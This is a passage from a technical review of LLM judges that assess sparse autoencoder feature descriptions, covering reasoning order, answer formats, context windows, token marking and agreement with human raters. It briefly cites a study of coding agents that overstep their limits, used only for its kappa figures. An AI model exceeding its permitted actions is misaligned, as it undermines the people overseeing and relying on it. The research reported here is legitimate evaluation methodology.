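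Stronger judges may depend less on writing an explanation before the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed this usual step and measured how consistent the verdicts were. On difficult items, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed about as consistent or improved slightly. Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate, though, since a judge can repeat the same mistake.

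The benefit of written reasons also depends on how the researcher reads the score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability, and found that judges that did not reason first were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons.

The most direct test of field order is in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria. The researchers varied only whether a written critique came before the verdict, after it or not at all. They treated the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct.

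Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it. GPT-OSS-20B normally reasons before its visible answer, so its verdict-first results are weak evidence of how it judges without reasoning.

Giving the verdict before the critique also made the judges answer yes more often than the reverse order did. They accepted more of the criteria that an answer met, but also more of those it didn't. With features, this could produce many false positives, because features are inactive at nearly all tokens.

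These results favour having the judge reason before answering when the question is hard but within its ability. Recognising that "tight end" is a football position takes little reasoning. Deciding whether "is" introduces a formal definition might take more, but whether written reasons would help there is untested.

### The chain-of-thought test for descriptions

The closest experiment on sparse autoencoder features concerned writing descriptions, not judging them. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, a chain-of-thought prompt, which has the model write out intermediate steps. It listed up to five of the marked words, noted what the passages had in common, and then proposed a description.

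| Prompt for the explainer | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score | Median embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| With chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Random description, for comparison | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The extra steps took much more time and computation without improving the medians, so the researchers left them out of their main experiments. According to an appendix, chain of thought slightly raised the scores, but these medians don't show that increase. The judge returned only 0s and 1s in every condition, so the result doesn't show whether a judge should reason first.

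### What a strict format costs

A researcher can force a verdict by taking whichever permitted answer the model scores highest. Villuri and colleagues compared this with letting the judge write up to 500 tokens and then extracting its conclusion. Accuracy differed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, and by 6.7 points at most.

But forcing an answer hid the judges' indecision. On one benchmark, three Qwen3 judges would not have started with a verdict on 12 to 49% of the pairs unless forced to. When forced, they picked whichever response came first in about nine out of ten of those cases, even after the researchers swapped the two. Accuracy barely changed because both methods were near chance on these pairs.

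A question about one token has no first response for a forced judge to default to, but the judge might default to something else, such as yes. One safeguard that takes little compute is to check whether the model's most likely next token is a permitted answer, and to let it write freely if not. In these experiments, that would have required free writing for only about 15% of the readings. All five judges had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the experiments tested single-character answers, not JSON. A schema that opens with a reasons field lets the judge reason before it answers, so its effect on the judge's answers could be different.

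Zhang and colleagues found that judging all criteria in a single call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller judge more likely to output "yes". Detection and fuzzing also collect several answers per call, but they apply one description to five passages rather than several criteria to one answer.

Some evidence suggests that a strict answer format can work for judging features. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Llama 3 70B read the five tokens that a feature promotes most and had to answer yes or no to whether they shared one coherent meaning. Its answers closely matched those of a rule based on fixed criteria. However, the model judged a list of tokens rather than a token in context, and the experiment did not test a version with written reasons.

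### Do the reasons explain the verdict?

Anyone can check the example record's claim that nothing in the sentence concerns shares, but it is much harder to establish that the judge answered no for that reason.

A judge can have relevant information and still not use it in its verdict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested fact-checking judges on claims with evidence on both sides, for which the correct verdict was "conflicting". The judges often answered "supported" or "refuted" instead. Xu then asked them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was mixed. Two judges answered yes in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly given a one-sided verdict. They answered yes in fewer than 12% of the cases where a one-sided verdict had been correct, so they were not just answering yes every time.

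Experiments on judges' internal activity suggest the same. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) recorded two judges' activity just before the judges rated news summaries, then trained simple models, called probes, to predict experts' ratings from it. On fluency, Gemma 3's own scores had an agreement of −0.42 with the experts, which is worse than chance, while a probe using 42 sparse autoencoder features reached 0.56. On factual consistency, however, Gemma 3's own scores did better than the probe's, at 0.64 against 0.56. The probes, unlike the judge, had learned from expert ratings, so some of their advantage may come from learning the experts' standards.

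*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found large gains from probes on some benchmarks and almost none on others. It also found that altering a judge's activity could typically flip the verdict from a little over halfway through the network. So when a judge gives its verdict first, much of the decision is made before it writes any explanation.

Even when a judge's reasons agree with its verdict, they may not have led to it. Zhang and colleagues found that, in seven of eight settings, critiques supported the verdict more often when the judge wrote them after giving it. This would be expected if critiques serve to justify an answer already given.

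Asking another model to check the reasons may not help. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, judges had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.56 when asked whether an explanation's reasons were true. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

None of these experiments tested a judge's written reasons for its verdicts on feature relevance. A simple test would be to change the details cited in those reasons and run the judge again. For example, if a judge's stated reason for marking "short" irrelevant to share prices is that it describes a walk, one could replace "walk" with "position" and adjust the rest of the sentence to fit. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason was probably not decisive.

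### Verdicts and probabilities

A bare yes treats a near-certain answer and a coin toss alike. Where a provider exposes the model's token probabilities, a researcher can recover the difference. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. Let q(v) be the probability of token v at the point where the verdict belongs, and let Y and N be the sets of tokens that count as yes and no, including variants such as "Yes" and "yes":

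p(yes) = Σ_Y q(v) / (Σ_Y q(v) + Σ_N q(v))

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.10, "No" 0.20, and other tokens the remaining 0.20. Then p(yes) is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. But p(yes) is also 0.75 if the yes tokens total 0.006 and the no tokens 0.002, even though the model was almost certain to write something else. Each record should therefore include the total probability of the permitted answers alongside p(yes).

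The score that Schulz and Fallows compute from two logits is the special case with one token on each side. Paulo and colleagues also suggest using token probabilities to improve detection and fuzzing. To check whether such scores are calibrated, one could take many tokens that score near 0.8 and see whether the right answer is yes for about 80% of them.

Written reasons make p(yes) harder to interpret. Once a judge has written an argument that a token fits, it will probably give "yes" a probability close to 1, so p(yes) mostly reflects the argument it happened to write. Estimating the full sum in the earlier formula would require sampling several sets of reasons and averaging the results, which takes several times as much compute. Getting the probability from a call without reasons and requesting the reasons separately takes less, but the reasons then accompany a different answer from the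 one that gave the probability.

A *typed decision model* takes a text or data record, a question and a list of options declared with the request, and returns a probability for each option without writing any free text (*Typed Decision Models*, 2026). *GLiDE* (2026) gives the example of a parcel that arrived damaged, with probabilities for four possible responses: refund 0.64, replace 0.21, escalate 0.11 and ask for more information 0.04.

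*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes the calculation. The model computes a score z for each option and converts the scores to probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_l / T), summed over all the options l.

The temperature T controls how concentrated the probabilities are. For a question about a feature, the options could be "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". Their probabilities add up to 1, so none is left for other tokens. An answer with a high probability can still be wrong. When a request contains several questions, these models answer each one without seeing the other answers, which avoids the influence between fields described above.

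Jev, which Chen used to simulate activations, is a model of this kind. Its predictions depended strongly on having the right description, but two open typed decision models did no better with the right description than with one from another feature. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) distinguishes an option's short label from its accompanying definition, and its title names a further risk. If the label overrides the definition, a model could answer yes to an option called "relevant" even when the definition is narrower, such as "the marked token is an instance of the description".

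When something goes wrong, the main drawback of a structured answer is that it comes without reasons. Some systems combine structured answers with written reasons. *Decision Models* (2026) describes one that makes a quick estimate, sometimes generates a written thought, and then updates the probabilities.

### When the judge cannot tell

A "cannot tell" option lets the judge report that a passage doesn't contain enough information to decide whether a feature fits a token. For example, if a passage is cut off right after the word "bank", it may be unclear whether a feature for rivers fits that word. *Less is Enough* (2026) lets the explainer answer "Cannot Tell" when it finds no pattern in a feature's passages, but that answer is about describing the feature, not judging whether it fits a token.

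Judges may choose a side even when they have a more suitable option. Xu described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, told the judges not to reduce such cases to one side, and included three examples. Four recent judges still chose a side on 21 to 48% of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. They also chose a side at similar rates when the evidence was insufficient.

Treating a probability near 0.5 as "cannot tell" would miss many such cases. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a panel of three judges answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, although the evidence included an exception for some people with lung disease.

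Researchers can also use a rule to decide when a judge abstains. *Rehearse* (2026) has a judge compare each pair of options in both orders and counts the verdict only if the two answers agree. The share of items that receive a verdict is the *coverage*, and accuracy on those items is the *selective accuracy*. If a judge gives verdicts on 80 of 100 items and 72 are correct, its coverage is 80% and its selective accuracy is 90%. Reporting selective accuracy alone would favor judges that skip hard items.

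The same concern applies when van der Ben and colleagues have a judge rate how clearly ordinary passages express a concept. They discard the ambiguous passages, so their yes-or-no labels cover only clear cases. For single tokens, separate options for "not enough text" and "description unclear" may also help, because the first calls for a longer window and the second for a better description.

### What the reasons are good for

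Even if the judge's written reasons don't reliably show how it reached its verdict, they can help a person work out why a verdict and an activation disagree. The cases below are invented, and the feature is active at the marked token in each.

| Description | Marked token | The judge's reasons for "no" | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short selling and other bets on falling share prices | a **short** walk | The word gives the length of a walk | The description is too narrow, or the feature fires erratically |
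| Words for a brief time or a small distance | a **short** walk | The word describes a person's height | The judge misread the text |
| Football positions, specifically the tight end | defensive **end** | This is a different position | The description allows two readings |

A bare "no" would look the same in all three rows. Only the middle one is a reason to change the judge.

Paulo and colleagues examined such cases without written reasons, but their work shows how useful the cases can be. Besides the linking-verb and web-address features described earlier, they looked at a feature whose description covered verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate movement. Its embedding score was 0.74, but its simulation score was 0.04. In one passage, the simulator predicted activity on "waited" and an unrelated "to", but missed the phrase "to close down", where the feature was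 active. The description matched the general character of the passages but was too vague to pick out the right tokens.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) collect written reasons from a model that judges descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. The judge scores from 1 to 5 whether a description correctly links what activates a feature to what the feature does to the output, and adds a brief rationale. The rationales help diagnose poor descriptions, but the researchers withhold them from the human raters and from a second judge that checks the scores. Someone auditing verdicts about tokens could similarly record their own answer before reading the judge's reasons.

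## What the judge must be shown

A prompt about one token needs a description of the feature, a passage of text and a way to identify the token. Researchers can also add activation values, example passages or the tokens that the feature promotes. Most experiments on these inputs change what the explainer is given, so they test the judge only indirectly, through the description it receives.

### How much text

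The longest windows in common use are more than seven times as long as the shortest. The table includes two public tools that Chen examined: Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their descriptions and scores, and SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

| Window | Where it appears | Text before the most active token |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tokens | Neuronpedia's stored tests for GPT-2 small | usually 8 tokens |
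| 21 tokens | SAEBench's detection test | usually 10 tokens |
| 32 tokens | Paulo and colleagues | 0 to 31 tokens |
| 64 tokens | Chen's own test passages | 0 to 63 tokens |
| 127 tokens | Neuronpedia's stored tests for Gemma 2 2B | 0 to 126 tokens |

The model being studied often had much more context than the judge. Paulo and colleagues ran theirs on stretches of 256 tokens, so an activation near the end could depend on more than 200 tokens outside a judge's 32-token window.

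They also compared passages of 16, 32 and 64 tokens. The median fuzzing scores were 0.75, 0.76 and 0.74, so they concluded that length made no significant difference. But they appear to have changed the passages that the explainer read, so the result mainly shows how length affects the descriptions it writes. The median would also barely change if only a few features needed more text.

Chen varied the judge's window directly. Jev had an average simulation score of 0.478 on Neuronpedia's 17-token examples and 0.331 on new 64-token passages, but the two sets differed in other ways. To isolate length, for each of 43 features Chen took up to 20 places where the feature was active, added five passages where it was inactive, and cropped the text in four ways.

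| Position of the strongest activation | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| In the middle | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Random | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Shorter windows raised the score by 0.084 on average, and did so for 40 of the 43 features. Centring lowered it by 0.006. Chen had planned to repeat the test with Llama 3.1 8B but did not, so the result covers only one judge.

The correlation depends on the number of inactive tokens, so a higher correlation on shorter passages doesn't mean that judges read better with less text. Suppose a feature is active at 20 tokens spread over 25 passages, and a judge flags 16 of the active tokens and 2% of the inactive ones. In 17-token passages, that makes about 8 false alarms and a correlation of 0.71. In 64-token passages, it makes about 32 false alarms and a correlation of 0.51, although the judge's accuracy on active and on inactive tokens hasn't changed. Scores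 from different passage lengths are therefore not comparable, and the experiment doesn't show which length gives the best verdict on a single token.

### Features that depend on distant text

Researchers can check whether a window is long enough by running the studied model on the window alone and seeing whether the feature still fires. When Chen did this with Neuronpedia's short GPT-2 examples, the new activations had a median correlation of 0.978 with the stored ones. For most of those features, 17 tokens seem to contain nearly all the context that affects the activation.

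The check works only if the window begins with the special token that marks the start of a text. Without that token, the median correlation was 0.082. The model's vector for the first real token was about 29 times as long as usual, and most of the autoencoder's activation was on that token.

GPT-2 may be an easy case. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate one of the model's layers instead of reconstructing its activity. They used the model's weights to find tokens that should activate each feature, then ran the model to check whether those tokens activated it without any particular context. This worked for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2, but only 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Some of the other features may depend only on the previous word, not on more distant text.

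A judge can need a long window of text to assess feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The feature fires on things the text has already mentioned or refers to with words like "the", "this" or "former". If an article introduces a ferry and comes back to it 100 tokens later, a judge with a short window can't tell that the ferry has come up before.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues could not see this pattern from the active tokens alone. They found it by measuring how much each earlier token s contributed to the feature at token t through one of the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens:

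contribution = A(t, s) · (u · x_s)

A(t, s) is the weight that the head gives to s when processing t, and x_s is the vector at s. The vector u picks out the information that would activate the feature once the head has copied it to t. The researchers masked all tokens except those with unusually large contributions and gave the result to the explainer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) also describes giving an explainer the contributions of other tokens to the most active token.

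A judge could receive the same kind of shortened passage, which keeps a clue from 100 tokens back but omits most of the text in between. But the researcher would have to shorten the passages for tokens where the feature is inactive in the same way, or the format would reveal where it is active.

Short windows also limit what a description can contain. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which is about crosscoders, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the explainer was given five tokens on either side of each active token and had to answer in fewer than 20 words. It could not have detected that a feature depended on the previous paragraph. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to miss such features and relied on low scores to filter out the bad descriptions. A feature with a clear meaning can therefore receive a low score because the window was too short.

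Giving the judge more text does not always make its verdict a better predictor of whether the feature fires. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests descriptions on complete passages of 128 tokens, shows a feature that fires on "wait" both when a writer abandons one line of reasoning for another and when the word has nothing to do with reasoning. Suppose the feature's description mentions only the switch in reasoning. With enough context, a judge would correctly decide that "wait" in "Please wait by the entrance" does not fit the description, but the feature might fire there anyway. The added context would then make the verdict a worse predictor of firing, even though it helped the judge apply the description correctly.

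### Text after the token

A token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it, so in "The pitcher broke when it hit the kitchen floor", the activation at "pitcher" cannot reflect the words that follow. A baseball feature might well fire there. If it does, a judge that reads the whole sentence would correctly say that the baseball description doesn't fit, but a test of whether the feature fired would mark that answer wrong.

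The 2023 simulation method avoids this problem because GPT-4's prediction for each token could not draw on later tokens. Jev, like the judges in fuzzing and detection, normally receives the text on both sides of the token.

Chen measured the difference by hiding the later text from Jev for 100 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The average score fell by 0.0023, from 0.185 to 0.182, and about as many neurons' scores rose as fell. So later text contributes little to a typical simulation score. It could still matter at an ambiguous token, because the few tokens whose meaning becomes clear only afterwards would barely affect an average over all tokens. The test also used neurons whose scores were already low, not sparse autoencoder features.

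The passage should stop at the marked token when the judge is asked whether the feature fires there. If the judge is asked whether the feature fits the token, the prompt should also include the later text, since readers normally use it to work out what a word means.

Where a passage starts can also affect whether a feature activates. Eight of the features that Tian and colleagues tested had interpretability scores above 0.9 but were inactive on every newly written passage. Three of them may have been inactive because the new passages opened with the words meant to activate the feature. A judge can't tell whether a window begins at the start of the document or partway through unless the prompt includes that information.

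### How broad the description is

The buffer and food features described earlier show that neither way of choosing the explainer's passages is always better. Paulo and colleagues scored both descriptions of each feature on passages from its whole activation range.

| Feature | Passages given to the explainer | Description, shortened | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Strongest activations | Something that separates or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
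| Buffers | Whole range | Separation in space or time; "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest activations | Food, often leftovers, and eating or storing it | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Words near prepositions, articles and signs of possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

A judge could apply the broader food description to almost any English sentence.

Across more than 500 features, descriptions based on passages from the whole activation range scored slightly better than those based on the strongest passages alone. Taking equal numbers of passages from each part of the range gave median scores of 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for the strongest passages. Descriptions based on the strongest passages were better at ruling out inactive text but missed more of the weak activations. They may still suit questions about single tokens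 in ordinary text, since a feature is inactive at nearly all of those tokens.

A description can also name the right word and still be too loose. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give the example of a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". One of their tests, *clarity*, has a language model write passages from the description and compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on ordinary text:

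clarity = |2 · P(a_c > a_n) − 1|

Here a_c is the activation on a passage written to match the description, and a_n is the activation on an ordinary passage. If the written passage has the higher activation 90% of the time, clarity is 0.8. The description "belt" scored poorly on clarity because passages about belts seldom activated the feature. It did well on the tests that used only natural text, perhaps because the sample contained few mentions of ordinary belts. A judge given this description would probably judge the feature relevant to a mention of a leather belt.

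Testing a description on new text can reveal such limits. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes several descriptions of a feature, writes sentences to test them, checks how strongly the feature responds, and revises the descriptions. One feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to locks in program code, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. It stayed inactive on "He turned the lock on the door", so the final description excludes everyday uses of the word. The published description of a feature in Qwen3 4B covered negative contractions in general, but the feature fired only on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't".

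These revisions helped more with writing new activating text than with predicting activations on existing text. In layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, the score for writing new text rose from 0.30 to 0.80, while the score for predicting activations rose only from 0.65 to 0.70. The samples were small, with ten features per layer. Predicting activations is closer to the judge's task, but existing text may contain few cases like the door lock, where an explicit exclusion would make a difference.

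### Marking the token

If the judge is rating one token, the prompt should show where the token is and repeat its text. Chen gave Jev passages in which every token had a number, then asked about each token by number and text. With four answer levels, the average score across 49 features was 0.497. When the question gave only the number, so that Jev had to look up the token in the passage, the average fell to 0.335. Leaving out the text shortened the input by about a fifth.

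Delimiters around the token let the judge see it in context. They should enclose exactly the text that the model processed as one token, even if that is only part of a word. The "can't" feature, for instance, responds to the fragment "'t" after "can". If the delimiters enclosed all of "can't", the judge could not tell which part the question was about.

### Activation values and example passages

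Activation values seem to help the explainer slightly. When Paulo and colleagues left them out of the explainer's prompt, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.75 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.73. This fits their view that whether a token is active matters more than how strongly it is active.

The judge should not see the feature's value at the token being judged, even when the question is about fit, because a high value suggests that the description should apply. Values on other passages don't have this problem, and they could show the judge that a feature responds strongly to bridges and weakly to ferries, which a short description might leave out.

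Example passages could fill other gaps. The description of the web-address feature discussed earlier did not show which part of a link activates it, but a few links with the active tokens marked would. Intruder tests, in which the judge picks the passage that doesn't belong with the others, use examples and no description.

The closest evidence on giving a judge raw examples comes from *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activity to push its output towards a concept. A judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read one, two, four or eight texts and had to pick the matching concept from ten descriptions.

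The judge was right 95.8% of the time after reading one text known to express the concept, and 99.4% after reading eight. It was nearly as accurate with texts from a model trained to write strongly activating examples, at 93.7% after one and 95.8% after eight. With the eight best matches from a corpus of 10 million tokens, it was right only 61.4% of the time, far less often than with a single text from either of the other sources.

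It is unclear how far this applies to sparse autoencoder features. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave an explainer the specially written texts for such features, its descriptions were worse than those based on corpus passages. The judge also had a different task, matching examples to a description instead of using both to decide about a new token. If a judge does receive examples, they should come from different documents than the test passages, so that it can't succeed by recognising repeated text.

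### The tokens a feature promotes

Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write next. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that promotes words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested feature descriptions based on activating passages, on promoted tokens, and on both. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, GPT-4o mini read three sets of texts, each generated with a different feature amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description.

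Activating passages generally gave better results on the input test, and promoted tokens on the output test. For Gemma 2, combining them improved both results by 6 to 10% over the best single source. Giving the explainer all the raw data or putting the separate descriptions side by side worked better than having a language model merge the descriptions into one summary.

A judge's prompt could likewise put what activates the feature on one line and what it promotes on another. Otherwise the judge may mark the wrong token as relevant. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature that fires on words like "on" and promotes phrases such as "the basis of". A judge shown only the promoted phrase would probably pick "basis", which comes after the word that the feature fires on.

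Promoted tokens are most useful when the question is about effect, though they show only what the feature tends to do in general.

### A worked example

The prompts below are invented, but the description is based on the program-lock feature from Gemma 2 2B. In the first prompt, the judge has almost no context.

```
Description: Locks in program code that stop two threads from
using the same data at once. Not locks on doors, boxes or bicycles.

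Text, cropped at the start: with <<lock>>

Does the description suit the marked token "lock"?
Answer yes, no or cannot_tell.
```

The right answer is "cannot_tell". The words could come from a computer program or from an auction catalogue, so a judge that had to answer yes or no would be guessing. The second prompt has the same description and question but more text.

```
Description: Locks in program code that stop two threads from
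using the same data at once. Not locks on doors, boxes or bicycles.

Text, from the start of the document to the marked token:
def deposit(account, amount, lock):
    with <<lock>>

Does the description suit the marked token "lock"?
Answer yes, no or cannot_tell.
```

Now the answer is yes. If the text is "Oak writing box, about 1880, brass hinges, with <<lock>>", the answer is no. Both texts end in the same two words, so the judge can tell them apart only by the earlier words. The answer also depends on the description. If it were just "locks", the answer would be yes for both texts, and the judge would have no reason to expect the feature to be inactive on the writing box.

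If the catalogue entry had another 60 words between "writing box" and "with lock", a 17-token window might again give the judge too little context, even though the model would still receive the whole entry.

A document that opens with "With lock and key" is harder. The words "and key" make it fairly clear that this is not program code, so a prompt about fit should include them, and the answer is no. But the model computed the activation from "With lock" alone, so a prompt about firing should stop there, and "cannot_tell" is then a reasonable answer.

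## Comparisons with human raters

Whether a description fits a token depends on how people would read the description, so human answers are the natural check on a model judge. But most studies that compare human raters with model judges use scores for whole features rather than answers about single tokens.

### Rating descriptions on a four-point scale

Paulo and colleagues showed people a description and a passage and asked how the two were related. The options resembled the 0 to 3 rubric from the Claude work:

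- **1:** the description is not related to the text.
- **2:** it is vaguely related to the text.
- **3:** it is incomplete, but what it names is present in the text.
- **4:** it describes the activation of the tokens.

The study covered 700 passages and 81 descriptions. The researchers averaged the ratings for each description over at least five passages, then compared the averages with five automatic scores.

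| Automatic score | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

The three scores that come from asking a judge clearly did better than the two that don't. The order among those three is less certain because, with only 81 descriptions, a rough 95% interval for the fuzzing figure runs from 0.55 to 0.79, which includes the figures for the other two judge-based scores.

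None of these figures comes from comparing a person's verdict with a judge's on the same passage. The human average measures how well the description fits the text, while the fuzzing score also depends on whether the feature fires where its description fits.

### Finding the odd passage out

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, gave people and models the same task without a description of the feature. In *intruder detection*, the rater sees five numbered passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature, and the rater has to pick the one that doesn't. In the paper's example, the feature is for units of measurement, and a passage about a dog walking is the intruder among passages such as "10 tons of wheat" and "2000 kg of steel".

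The four active passages all come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range and have delimiters around their active tokens. The intruder is a passage that activates some other feature. It has delimiters around randomly chosen tokens, about as many as an active passage has on average, so a rater can't find it just by looking for the passage without marks. A feature's score is the share of correct picks, averaged over the tenths of the range, and random guessing would score 20% on average.

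The human raters were Paulo and Belrose. They shuffled the features so that they rarely saw the same one several times in a row, and they did not know which part of the activation range the passages came from. But they had designed the test and knew that the intruder's marks were random, which could have helped them spot it, so ordinary readers might do worse.

They tested 105 features from four autoencoders for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and picked the intruder 64% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78% when the passages came from the top of the activation range. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

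Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores for the 105 features had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. It generally scored a little lower than people did, so there was little sign that it was using patterns people can't see. In a comparison on 56 features, Gemini 2.0 Flash, QwQ 32B and Llama 3.1 70B had Pearson correlations of 0.76 to 0.80 with the human scores. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of only 0.52, and its accuracy was 27%, barely above chance. All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025.

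The human scores are noisy because each is based on only 10 to 20 sets of passages. If a person's true accuracy on a feature is 64%, the score from 15 sets will typically be off by about 12 points. This noise lowers the measured correlation, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.83.

Two people did the task for 40 features, and their scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. With only three to five sets per feature, these figures are too rough to show whether Claude agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

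The human intruder scores also correlated more strongly with fuzzing scores (0.77) than with detection scores (0.48). Fuzzing and intruder detection both show the rater which tokens are active, while detection scoring doesn't. Fuzzing was also closer than detection to the human ratings in the four-point study. Both results support marking the token when the aim is to match human readers.

In another version of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different part of the activation range. When the other four had the strongest activations and the odd one had the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51% of the time. In the reverse case, it did worse than guessing, at about 13%. So strong and weak activations often look different to a judge, and a comparison with human raters that uses only strong ones could overstate how well a judge would do on ordinary text.

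### A match rate of 97%

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *C2R*, a paper about a training method that reduces absorption. They used GPT-5-mini to judge the resulting features. To check its judgments, they recruited three people at a university, with high-school-level English, to repeat the procedure for 30 features from Gemma 2 2B.

For each feature, each person looked at passages that activate it and wrote a one-sentence description. They then read 15 new passages and listed those in which the feature should be active on at least one word. Each person gave 450 answers in total. The last column compares the person's accuracy score for each feature with GPT-5-mini's.

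| Person | Same answer as GPT-5-mini | Different answers, out of 450 | Pearson correlation of feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 15 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 11 | 0.86 |
| Average | 97.3% | 12 | 0.74 |

The correlation is lower than the match rate might suggest because the features hardly differ in quality. GPT-5-mini's average score for these kinds of autoencoder was about 0.92. With 15 passages per feature, one different answer changes a feature's score by nearly 0.07, so a few disagreements are enough to reorder the features.

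A high match rate means less if few of the passages were active, because two raters can agree often just by both saying no. If each rater independently says no to a random 95% of tokens, both say no with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and both say yes with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so they agree on about 90.5% of tokens by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, gives the formula:

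κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows three invented pairs of raters who each judge 400 tokens.

| Pair | Both yes | Only one says yes | Both no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each says yes to 20 tokens at random | 1 | 38 | 361 | 90.5% | 0 |
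| Each says yes to 20 tokens after reading | 15 | 10 | 375 | 97.5% | 0.74 |
| Each says yes to 2 tokens after reading | 0 | 4 | 396 | 99% | −0.005 |

The first two pairs differ by only 7 points in raw agreement, but the first pair agrees on one yes answer and the second on 15. The third pair has the highest agreement and the lowest kappa. Its raters may be competent, but there are too few yes answers to tell. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports that Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation and −0.01 and −0.02 on two others, and attributes the near-zero values to the rarity of those violations.

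Jin and colleagues do not report what share of the passages in the user study were active, but two things suggest that it was well above 5%. They used the code of *SAEBench* (2025), whose default test has 10 random passages and 4 active ones. In their sample prompt, for a feature that responds to round shapes, five of the 15 passages mention something round or circular. If the people and GPT-5-mini each said yes to a third of the passages, chance agreement would be 56%, and a match rate of 97.3% would give a kappa of about 0.94. If they each said yes to only 5%, kappa would still be about 0.7.

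The agreement is real, but most of the passages were easy to judge. In the sample prompt, nine of the 15 passages have nothing to do with roundness, such as one about online trading and a list of Asian countries, and any literate person or model would reject them. The only one that takes some thought mentions the "eleventh round" of a racing series. The human raters also worked from their own descriptions, and they probably couldn't have matched the judge so closely if the exact wording had mattered much.

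For single tokens in ordinary text, the imbalance would be far worse, because features are rarely active. A human study therefore needs to include extra tokens that are likely to get a yes. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) does something similar for image models by sampling the most informative images more often and reweighting the results to represent all images. This cuts the cost about 30-fold compared with uniform sampling. Earlier human studies had rated only the images with the strongest activations.

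### Agreement on a feature and agreement on a token

Averages can be enough to compare how clear different autoencoders' features are. However, a high correlation between feature scores doesn't guarantee that an individual judgment about whether a feature is relevant to a token is right.

Suppose a person and a judge each say yes to 90% of the tokens tested for one feature, 50% for a second and 10% for a third, but choose those tokens independently. The correlation between their feature averages is 1. Yet they agree on only 82% of the tokens for the first and third features and 50% for the second, and kappa within each feature is 0.

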